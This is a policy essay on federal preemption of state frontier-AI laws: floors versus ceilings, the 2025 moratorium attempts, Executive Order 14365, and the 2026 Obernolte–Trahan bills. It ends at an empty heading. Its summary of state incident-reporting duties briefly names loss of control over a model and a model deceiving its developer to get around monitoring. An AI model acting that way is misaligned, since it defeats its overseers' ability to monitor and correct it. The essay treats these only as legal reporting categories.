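# Federal Preemption of State AI Laws: Minimum Standards or Maximum Limits

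## What floors and ceilings do to state law

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The US Congress and state legislatures can both regulate artificial intelligence (AI), so if Congress passes an AI statute, it must also decide what happens to existing state laws. It can set a minimum standard and let states demand more, or set a standard that states may not exceed. By early December 2026, Congress had done neither for AI, but California, New York and Illinois had each enacted a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

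Congress's power to preempt state law comes from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it even when their own state's law conflicts with it. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, sorts the case law into express preemption and two kinds of implied preemption, field and conflict.

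### Express, field and conflict preemption

Preemption is express when a statute contains a clause that displaces state law. Judges then argue about the clause's wording, where small differences matter a good deal. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) the Supreme Court read those words broadly enough to block state guidelines on fare advertising. The Federal Railroad Safety Act has a narrower clause, which lets states regulate until a federal rule "covering the subject matter" exists. In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993) the Court held that federal speed limits blocked a claim that a train had gone too fast, but it allowed a claim about poor warning devices at the same crossing because the federal rules on crossings did not "substantially subsume" that subject.

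Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause. Courts infer it when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave states no room. State law inside the field then fails even if it is consistent with federal law. Nuclear safety is one such field, but it does not cover every state restriction on nuclear plants. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new plants until a state agency found that there were adequate means of storing and disposing of their spent fuel, because the state's motive was economic. The Court has also warned that a long and detailed federal scheme does not by itself occupy a field.

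Conflict preemption covers two situations. In the first, nobody can obey both the federal law and the state law. The Court's example is a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil alongside a state ban on selling avocados with less than 8%. In the second, a company can obey both laws, but the state law is an obstacle to Congress's goal. Obstacle preemption is the looser doctrine because a judge first has to decide what that goal was.

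An express preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption, so a bill with a narrow clause can still displace more state law than the clause describes. Courts do apply a presumption against preemption, under which federal law leaves a state's traditional powers alone unless displacing them was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". But the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. In 2016 it suggested that the presumption has no role where a statute contains an express clause, and the federal appeals courts have since disagreed about how broadly that applies.

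### Three statutes, three designs

A floor is a federal minimum standard that leaves stricter state law in force. A ceiling is a federal rule that bars states from imposing stricter or additional requirements on the same subject. Companies must still meet the federal rule, so a ceiling is usually both a minimum and a maximum. A savings clause is statutory text that names state laws the federal act leaves in force.

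The federal health privacy rules are a floor. Section 264(c)(2) of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) preserves even "a contrary provision of State law" if its requirements are "more stringent" than the federal ones. If the federal rule allows a hospital to disclose a record without the patient's consent but state law requires consent, the hospital must get consent. The federal rules generally preempt contrary state privacy rules that are weaker, so a floor also displaces some state law. The federal statute on electronic fund transfers sets a floor by defining a state law as not "inconsistent" with the federal one if it gives consumers greater protection.

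The standard example of a ceiling is the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which bar states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court read that language broadly in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A balloon catheter had burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure, and he and his wife sued the manufacturer under New York common law, the judge-made law that governs negligence and defective products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before it went on sale. The Court ruled 8 to 1 for Medtronic, holding that "requirement" includes the duties that juries enforce through damages. A verdict that the catheter needed a safer design would therefore have added a New York requirement to the federal one.

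Two qualifications to this kind of clause matter for AI. States may keep requirements that parallel the federal ones and may award damages for violating them. Whether a clause blocks lawsuits also depends on its wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court read a boat-safety clause that barred "a law or regulation" as covering statutes and rules but not negligence suits. A state cannot, however, save an additional requirement by showing that a company could comply with both sets of rules. California made that argument for its slaughterhouse regulations in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) and lost because the federal meat statute prohibited additional requirements.

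The Clean Air Act sets a ceiling on state emission standards for new vehicles but makes an exception for California. Section 209 forbids states to adopt "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles". It directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive this ban for a state that regulated vehicle emissions before March 30, 1966, which only California had done. California has to determine that its standards are, taken together, "at least as protective of public health and welfare" as the federal ones, and the EPA can refuse the waiver only on grounds listed in the statute. Other states may adopt California's standards only if they copy them exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules.

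### When courts decide which one it is

Many statutes are less clear than these, and some have provisions that suggest a ceiling alongside others that suggest a floor. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act bars state safety standards that are not identical to the federal ones. But under its savings clause, meeting the federal standard does not "exempt any person from any liability under common law".

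In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court considered the two clauses together. Alexis Geier had crashed a 1987 Honda Accord that had no driver's airbag, and sued Honda for negligent design. The Court agreed with Geier that the express clause did not bar her suit, since reading it that way would have left the savings clause with no effect. But it ruled against her, 5 to 4, on obstacle preemption. The Department of Transportation had deliberately let carmakers choose from a "variety and mix" of passive restraints, to lower costs, encourage new technology and give drivers time to accept airbags. The majority held that a jury verdict that every such car needed an airbag would have defeated that plan, and that the savings clause put no "special burden" on implied preemption.

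A savings clause that preserves liability only in general terms protects less than it appears to. Courts have been more willing to enforce clauses stating that nothing in the act preempts a named category of state law. *Geier* also has limits. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), federal law again gave carmakers a choice, this time between two kinds of rear seatbelt, but the Court let the suit proceed because giving them that choice was not a significant federal objective.

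In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), by contrast, the Supreme Court treated federal drug labelling requirements as a minimum. Diana Levine lost a forearm to gangrene after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, and a Vermont jury found the drug's warning inadequate. Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of the warning settled what the label had to contain. The Court disagreed, 6 to 3, because Wyeth could have strengthened the label without waiting for FDA approval and so could have obeyed both federal and state law. It also noted that Congress had enacted a preemption clause for medical devices in 1976 but never one for prescription drugs.

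Makers of generic drugs, by contrast, cannot add a warning on their own, because federal law requires their labels to match the brand-name label. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held that federal law therefore blocked the injured patients' claims. As a result, a patient's right to sue over a missing warning can depend on whether the pharmacy dispensed the brand or the generic.

*Geier* may not be a safe guide to future cases. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called on the Court to abandon obstacle preemption, arguing that judges should not strike down state laws for conflicting with purposes that Congress never enacted. Their view was still in the minority when the Congressional Research Service updated its primer in 2023. If their view prevails, the wording of any AI preemption clause will matter even more.

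### The three state laws at stake

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their definitions nearly word for word. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained one or started to, and a large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

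The main duties overlap as well. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. These include a loss of control over a model, if it causes injury or death, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

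California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to the law firm Goodwin's client alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, a developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

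New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. The act also requires large developers to file ownership details with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and to pay a share of its costs (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation.

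Illinois added a duty that the other two lack, independent safety audits of frontier models. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate such audits. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency. The Senate-engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one Pritzker signed, requires an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer to check its compliance with the framework and transparency duties each year. It also requires the developer to publish a summary and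 a redacted copy of the audit report.

### A seven-day federal rule

Suppose Congress requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal agency within 7 days but does not require audits. A large developer that operates in all three states discovers a critical safety incident at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, and immediately recognizes it as one.

| Federal design | Incident reports due | Illinois audit from 2028 |
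|---|---|---|
| Floor | New York and Illinois by March 4; federal agency by March 8; California by March 16 | Required |
| Ceiling | Federal agency by March 8 | Depends on the clause's wording |
| Bar on state laws, no federal rule | None | Not required |

Under a federal floor, the developer has to meet New York's 72-hour deadline, which is the shortest. Reporting everywhere by Thursday morning meets all the deadlines, but the developer still has to file several reports because they go to different offices. State law may reduce the number of filings. California's emergency office may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own, and the federal deadline of 7 days is stricter than California's 15. New York has the same provision, but a 7-day rule is hard to call equivalent to a 72-hour one, so the developer would still have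 to file the New York report.

Under the ceiling, New York and Illinois would lose their shorter deadline, and the developer would have until the following Monday. California's 15-day deadline would not affect the timing either way, though a clause worded like the one for medical devices would probably remove California's separate filing too. The bigger loss would be the 24-hour emergency reports, which all three states require and which would also disappear unless Congress wrote its own version.

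If Congress bars state laws without setting a federal rule, the 7-day duty in the example disappears along with the state duties, and the developer decides whether to report. The moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 would have worked the same way. Congress did nearly the same for airlines in 1978, when it removed most federal economic regulation and barred states from replacing it with their own. The Constitution lets Congress regulate private parties but not give orders to states, so the airline provision works by giving carriers a federal right to operate free of such state rules, as the Supreme Court explained in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018).

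Congress could also enact the 7-day rule without mentioning state law. A developer could obey both laws by reporting within 72 hours, but it might still argue from *Geier* that Congress chose 7 days to give companies time to investigate before reporting. New York would answer with *Wyeth* that the 7-day rule was a minimum standard. The result would depend heavily on Congress's recorded reasons for choosing 7 days.

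A ceiling's effect on the audit requirement is harder to determine, because the federal act in the example contains no audit rule to compare it with. If the preemption clause bars requirements "in addition to" the federal ones, it plainly bars Illinois's annual audit. If the clause bars only state laws "covering" the subject matter of a federal rule, Illinois can cite *Easterwood* and argue that a rule on incident reports does not subsume auditing. Under a floor, the audit requirement stays. Complying with the federal act would not satisfy it, because under the engrossed Illinois text a federal law can substitute only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

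## Barring state AI laws without a federal standard

In Congress's debate over AI, a moratorium meant a temporary bar on state laws that, unlike a ceiling, put no federal standard in their place. Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to pass one. After both attempts failed, President Trump targeted the same state laws by executive order.

### Two earlier bars

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is the closer precedent in its wording. Its preemption clause, now in the U.S. Code's *Preemption of authority over prices, routes, and service*, forbids states to enforce a whole class of laws, like the AI moratorium. But Congress wrote that clause after forty years of federal control over fares and routes, so it knew how regulation had affected the industry. Congress also kept a federal regulator. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court's broad reading of the clause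 has made the Department of Transportation the main consumer protection authority for airlines. The AI moratorium named no agency for that role.

The airline clause is harsher in another respect. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the clause blocked frequent fliers' claims under Illinois's general consumer fraud statute, though it let them sue for breach of contract. The AI moratorium's sponsors said it spared general laws like the fraud statute, and much of the Senate fight was about whether its text did.

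Like the AI proposal, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 began as a temporary pause on state law for a young industry. For three years it barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access or discriminatory taxes on online commerce. Congress kept extending the pause and made it permanent in 2016, so a time limit is weak evidence that a bar will end. The tax act was much narrower than the AI moratorium. It cost states revenue but did not affect their safety and consumer rules. States that already taxed internet access could continue until 2020, whereas the AI moratorium would have suspended existing laws as well as new ones.

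### The House's ten-year ban

The first attempt was a clause in H.R. 1, the tax and spending package that Republicans called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The House text would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws. If the clause had taken effect with the rest of the bill on July 4, 2025, California could have enacted SB 53 that September but could not have collected a penalty under it until July 2035.

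The ban went well beyond frontier models. The bill defined an automated decision system as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". This definition could cover a spreadsheet model an insurer uses to set premiums.

The exceptions were narrower than they look. States could keep laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up procedures such as permitting. A second clause allowed requirements under generally applicable laws (those that do not single out AI, such as fraud or negligence law), as long as the requirements treated AI like comparable software. But the drafters joined these clauses with "and", so read literally, a fraud statute had to pass both tests, and no fraud statute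 has the primary purpose of helping companies deploy AI. A court could have avoided that result by holding that a general fraud statute does not "regulate" AI and so needs no exception. The clearest exception, which the House added before the final vote, covered provisions that carry criminal penalties.

### A condition on broadband money

Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass such bills by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, and their 53 seats were too few to overcome a filibuster. Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd Rule. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the rule bars provisions that do not affect the budget or affect it only incidentally. A flat ban on state laws involves no federal spending. The House clause appeared next to a $500 million appropriation, but that money was for the Commerce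 Department's own computer systems and had no connection to the states.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal money for states. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints his June 5 text in full. The text added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund for building internet networks, and made compliance with the ten-year moratorium a condition of funding. It named "a body of common law" as an example of a generally applicable law, no longer required such a law to treat AI like comparable software, and dropped the exception for criminal penalties. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech (2025), tying the ban to spending "smoothed the path" with the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd Rule.

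Senators then disagreed about how much money was at stake. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, Cruz described the program as "optional" and worth $500 million. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the conditions applied to the whole $42.45 billion BEAD fund, even for states that wanted none of the new money. Her example was Utah, which had a $317 million BEAD allocation and laws requiring businesses to disclose their use of AI. Utah would have gained about $3.7 million if the Commerce Department had divided the new $500 million in the same proportions as the BEAD fund.

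Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, took a position between the two. On their reading, the funding condition applied only to new money, but a separate clause let the Commerce Department take back any "grant funds" from a state out of compliance, not just the new grants. A state that accepted even a small share of the $500 million and later broke the moratorium by mistake could lose everything it had already received. A state that refused the new money was safer, but if the department took back its grant for another reason, such as poor performance, any replacement money would come with the moratorium attached.

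The parliamentarian cleared the provision over the weekend of June 21 but then reopened her review. On June 27, Senate Democrats announced that she would let the provision stay if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

That left a second Byrd Rule problem, described in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025). Under the text, no participating state "may enforce" its AI laws, and the penalty was not limited to loss of funding. Courts had let airlines sue to block state laws under similar wording in the 1978 act, so AI companies could probably have sued too. A grant can plausibly require a state to promise not to enforce its laws, but a right for outside companies to defeat those laws in court is much harder to describe as a grant condition. That right would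 also have made the "optional" program work like ordinary preemption in every state that joined.

### The five-year compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was one of the provision's leading critics. Her state's ELVIS Act protects recording artists against AI imitations of their voices, and she wanted to keep that law and state laws on child sexual abuse material. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise that would cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt certain kinds of law, including those on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

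The compromise presented these laws as examples of "generally applicable" law but protected them only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed out that the ELVIS Act targets AI systems almost exclusively, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. They concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely not be protected. A state could have argued that the burden test applied only to the last item on the list, common law. Arnold and Bullock thought this reading was weaker, partly because of a comma and partly because common law is the item least likely to burden AI disproportionately.

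Supporters read the list more generously. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* said that the new language "clarifies what was already true", because the moratorium had always exempted generally applicable laws. That defense does not address Blackburn's concern. States write laws on voice cloning or chatbots to address problems that AI created, and a law written for AI is not generally applicable in the usual sense.

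The compromise was also worse for states than Cruz's earlier draft in one respect, because it applied a burden test to common law and the earlier draft had not. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of labor unions, made this point in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Under the compromise, a company facing a negligence suit over an AI product could have argued that the suit itself was an undue burden. The moratorium would also have affected older laws. Louisiana has regulated automatic telephone dialers since 1991, and according to the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, the moratorium would have preempted such laws because they treat machines differently from human callers.

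### Ninety-nine to one

Opposition had been building in both parties for weeks. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) describes a letter against the ban from 260 Republican state legislators, 259 Democrats and one independent. Seventeen Republican governors also wrote to the Senate. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their own states had good AI laws, and some objected to putting popular broadband grants at risk. Unions, songwriters, child-safety groups and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon opposed the compromise. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* records support from business groups such as the National Association of Manufacturers, which wanted to avoid "a fifty-state patchwork" of rules.

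Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of June 30. In a statement to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, she said the language was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection. She also said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy.

At 4:24 the next morning, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to strike the moratorium (Senate Press Gallery floor log, 2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to strike. Such an amendment needed only four Republican votes if every Democrat backed it, and The Texas Tribune (2025) had already named Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as the moratorium's most ardent Republican opponents. Once Blackburn left the deal, Cruz's remaining allies had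 little reason to go on record for a provision that would probably lose.

House leaders tried again in November. Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they were seeking support to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defense authorization bill, which often carries unrelated measures. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Trump endorsed the idea, calling for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. The reported proposal, however, was a ban on enforcement, not a standard. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal "a poison pill". Congress passed the defense bill in December without the ban.

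### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directs federal agencies to act against state laws until Congress passes one.

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, including any that require AI models to alter truthful outputs or that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States with laws on the list would, as far as federal law allows, lose access to BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left after a state has paid for its networks. Other agencies had to consider whether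 they could reserve discretionary grants for states that have no conflicting AI law or that agree not to enforce one during the grant period. These funding conditions are close to the one that the Senate had removed from the budget bill five months earlier.

The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was also instructed to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This may be the most important instruction for frontier developers, because reporting and disclosure are the core of the California and New York laws. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was instructed to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

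Section 8 of the order required two White House advisers to draft a bill preempting state laws that conflict with the order's policy. The draft could not propose to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the draft bill, and nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law, although the White House said it would not target laws protecting children and consumers.

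An executive order cannot displace state law by itself. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and a president's instructions to the executive branch are none of these. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court considered a memorandum from President George W. Bush telling state courts to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican nationals. The Court held that the memorandum did not bind Texas because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president the power to impose that duty.

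An executive order can start proceedings that might end in preemption, but each route in this one has a weak point. The task force needs a judge to find that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal rule. One suggested ground, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, became harder to argue after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were in other states. An FCC rule can preempt state law only within the authority that Congress gave the agency, and the Communications Act, which covers communication by wire and radio, does not mention AI models. An FTC policy statement is weaker still, since in *Wyeth* the Court refused to defer to the FDA's stated view that federal law blocked suits over drug labels. The funding threat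 has the most immediate force because a state can lose money while litigation continues, but an agency may attach only the conditions that the statute authorizing a grant permits.

### What followed

Six months later, the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld any money, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June 14. In March 2026 the administration had released a "national policy framework", which changed no state's law but urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflict with its approach and to pass protections for children, intellectual property and free speech.

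The threat of a lawsuit could deter state legislators from pursuing AI bills even if no suit is filed, but the evidence to June 2026 suggests that it has not. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, told the Associated Press that state lawmakers, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. The bills had become narrower and focused more on how chatbots treat children and how employers use AI. The AP report attributed that change to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader bills, and did not attribute it to the order.

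States also kept legislating on frontier models. Illinois's SB 315 passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes. When asked about Trump's threat, its sponsor, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, described Illinois as "pretty independent."

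## How the 2026 frontier AI bills treat state law

The main frontier AI bills of 2026 would impose federal duties on frontier developers, unlike the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them. How much state law each bill would displace depends largely on its scope phrase, the words in the preemption clause that determine which state laws it covers.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the most detailed proposals. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had moved her to act. Obernolte and Trahan produced two preemption clauses in two months, the second much narrower than the first.

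### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on June 4. Under section 121, no state may "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release.

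The savings clause preserves laws of general applicability and common law remedies, such as product liability suits. It also preserves state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment and any powers the act gives states. The whole section expires after three years unless Congress renews it.

In exchange, large frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, report incidents and hire federally licensed auditors. These auditors, called independent verification organizations, would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate and whether it had kept its own promises. The audit section has the same three-year sunset, so if Congress did nothing, the federal audits would end on the day states regained their powers.

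Trahan's office called the arrangement "cooperative federalism" in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on the draft, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive audit reports and sue developers under the federal rules. The office cited the Clean Air Act as a model. That act also lets states set stricter limits for factories and power plants, but the draft gives states no such power over AI development.

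The preemption clause also has a broader scope than the duties. It covers laws on any AI model, while the frontier duties apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $50 million in the previous year, and some apply only above $500 million. For smaller models, section 121 would work much like the moratorium.

Trahan's office listed California's AB 2013 among the laws that the draft would preempt. AB 2013 requires generative AI developers of any size to post a summary of their training data. The office defended preempting it on the grounds that startups and open-source developers would no longer have to comply. The office also listed part of California's SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. The draft would replace that requirement with voluntary standards.

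### Would courts look at a law's wording or its effect?

According to Bullock, no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so observers disagreed about which state laws it covered. Some commentators thought it would displace only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave several state laws in place, including Illinois's SB 315, but Trahan's office had listed SB 315 among the laws the draft would "federalize".

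Bullock expects courts to apply the phrase "specifically regulating" according to what a state law does. A state law arguably does not have to mention AI development to meet that standard. He contrasts the phrase with the CAN-SPAM Act, the 2003 federal law on commercial email, which preempts a state law that "expressly regulates" such email. Under that test, a judge checks whether the state statute names email and regulates it.

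His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned, among other things, the sale of meat from animals that could not walk, and it argued that the federal clause covered slaughterhouse operations, not sales. The Supreme Court disagreed because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and because a state could otherwise regulate any slaughterhouse practice by banning the sale of the resulting meat.

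The same reasoning could apply to chatbots. Suppose a state bans companies from offering a chatbot that encourages children to harm themselves. The law is written as a rule on deployment, but a court might treat it as a rule on development if a company can comply only by retraining its model.

On this reading, the draft would almost certainly preempt AB 2013 and parts of a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Bullock was less sure about chatbot laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which regulate chatbot operators but may in practice require changes to training.

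States would have good replies. Bullock acknowledges that the clause in the meat statute was broader. The draft also expressly protects state laws on "offering" AI products, and its statement of purpose refers to state regulation "specifically targeting" model development. That language suggests that a law's aim matters more than its side effects. Bullock's reading is plausible but far from certain for a law that lets companies comply after training, such as by filtering a chatbot's answers.

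Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". Her claim is overstated, because the savings clause would preserve general civil rights and consumer laws, and the draft would add substantial federal audit duties. Her concern about child safety is better founded, since the draft has no exception for laws protecting children.

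Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the preemption. He favored one-to-one preemption, which displaces state law only on subjects where the federal act sets its own duties.

### The July bill

The next version moved toward that. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* on July 23 as H.R. 9925. Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

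- disclosure of information about catastrophic risk
- auditing and verification by outsiders
- incident reporting

The savings clause preserves four kinds of state law. States keep generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. They may regulate how businesses and individuals deploy or use AI, as long as those rules impose no substantive obligations on developers concerning training, evaluation or release. They also keep laws protecting minors from harm caused by the use of AI, and rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

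The federal duties cover the same three subjects. Large frontier developers would publish a safety framework, undergo an annual compliance audit and report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed verification organization to assess whether their precautions were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general who opted in could sue over violations of the reporting and audit duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

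The bill and the state laws still don't cover the same large developers. The state laws use a $500 million revenue test, while the bill requires revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over three years. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in such spending would have to publish a framework under California law but not under the federal bill. If section 9 displaced California's duty, no federal duty would replace it for that developer. The bill also lets a Commerce official raise the federal thresholds but not lower them.

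The incident-reporting subject may also be too broad. Its heading refers to "frontier AI", but it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only catastrophes. A state law requiring chatbot developers to report suicides among adult users could fall within it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* for including preemption and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had protected some whistleblowers from retaliation. However, the narrower preemption clause in section 9 covers disclosures and reports "by a developer", so California's protections for employees who report dangers would probably survive.

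Both versions also limit state law outside their main preemption clauses. Licensed verification organizations would be immune from state lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by models they had assessed. An injured person could bring only a federal claim for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The savings clauses would not preserve these state lawsuits, because each clause applies only to its own section.

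### Does "new" spare laws already in force?

The word "new" in section 9 could mean later in time, in which case states could continue to enforce SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 but could not add to them. It could instead mean additional to the federal duties, in which case existing state duties that go beyond the federal ones would also be preempted.

Commentators disagree on whether the clause preempts existing state laws or only new ones. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as preempting states "from passing new laws". *Congress moves at tech pace* treats all three existing laws as displaced and cites the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. The summary names the three laws and describes the clause as "aimed at" statutes like them.

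The bill's text gives some support to the first reading. "New" ordinarily refers to time. The June draft barred states from continuing their laws "in effect", and the July bill drops those words. But section 9 bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and a ban on enforcement adds little if the clause covers only laws that states could not have adopted. The sponsors' summary makes their aim fairly clear, but many judges give such documents little weight. Congress could remove the doubt by naming the three laws or setting a cutoff date.

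Even with a cutoff date, it would be unclear how the federal bill treats Illinois's SB 315, which is already law but has an audit duty that starts in 2028. If the federal bill became law in 2027, a court would have to decide whether SB 315 "imposes new substantive obligations" because its audit duty had not yet started.

### A permanent bar that starts first

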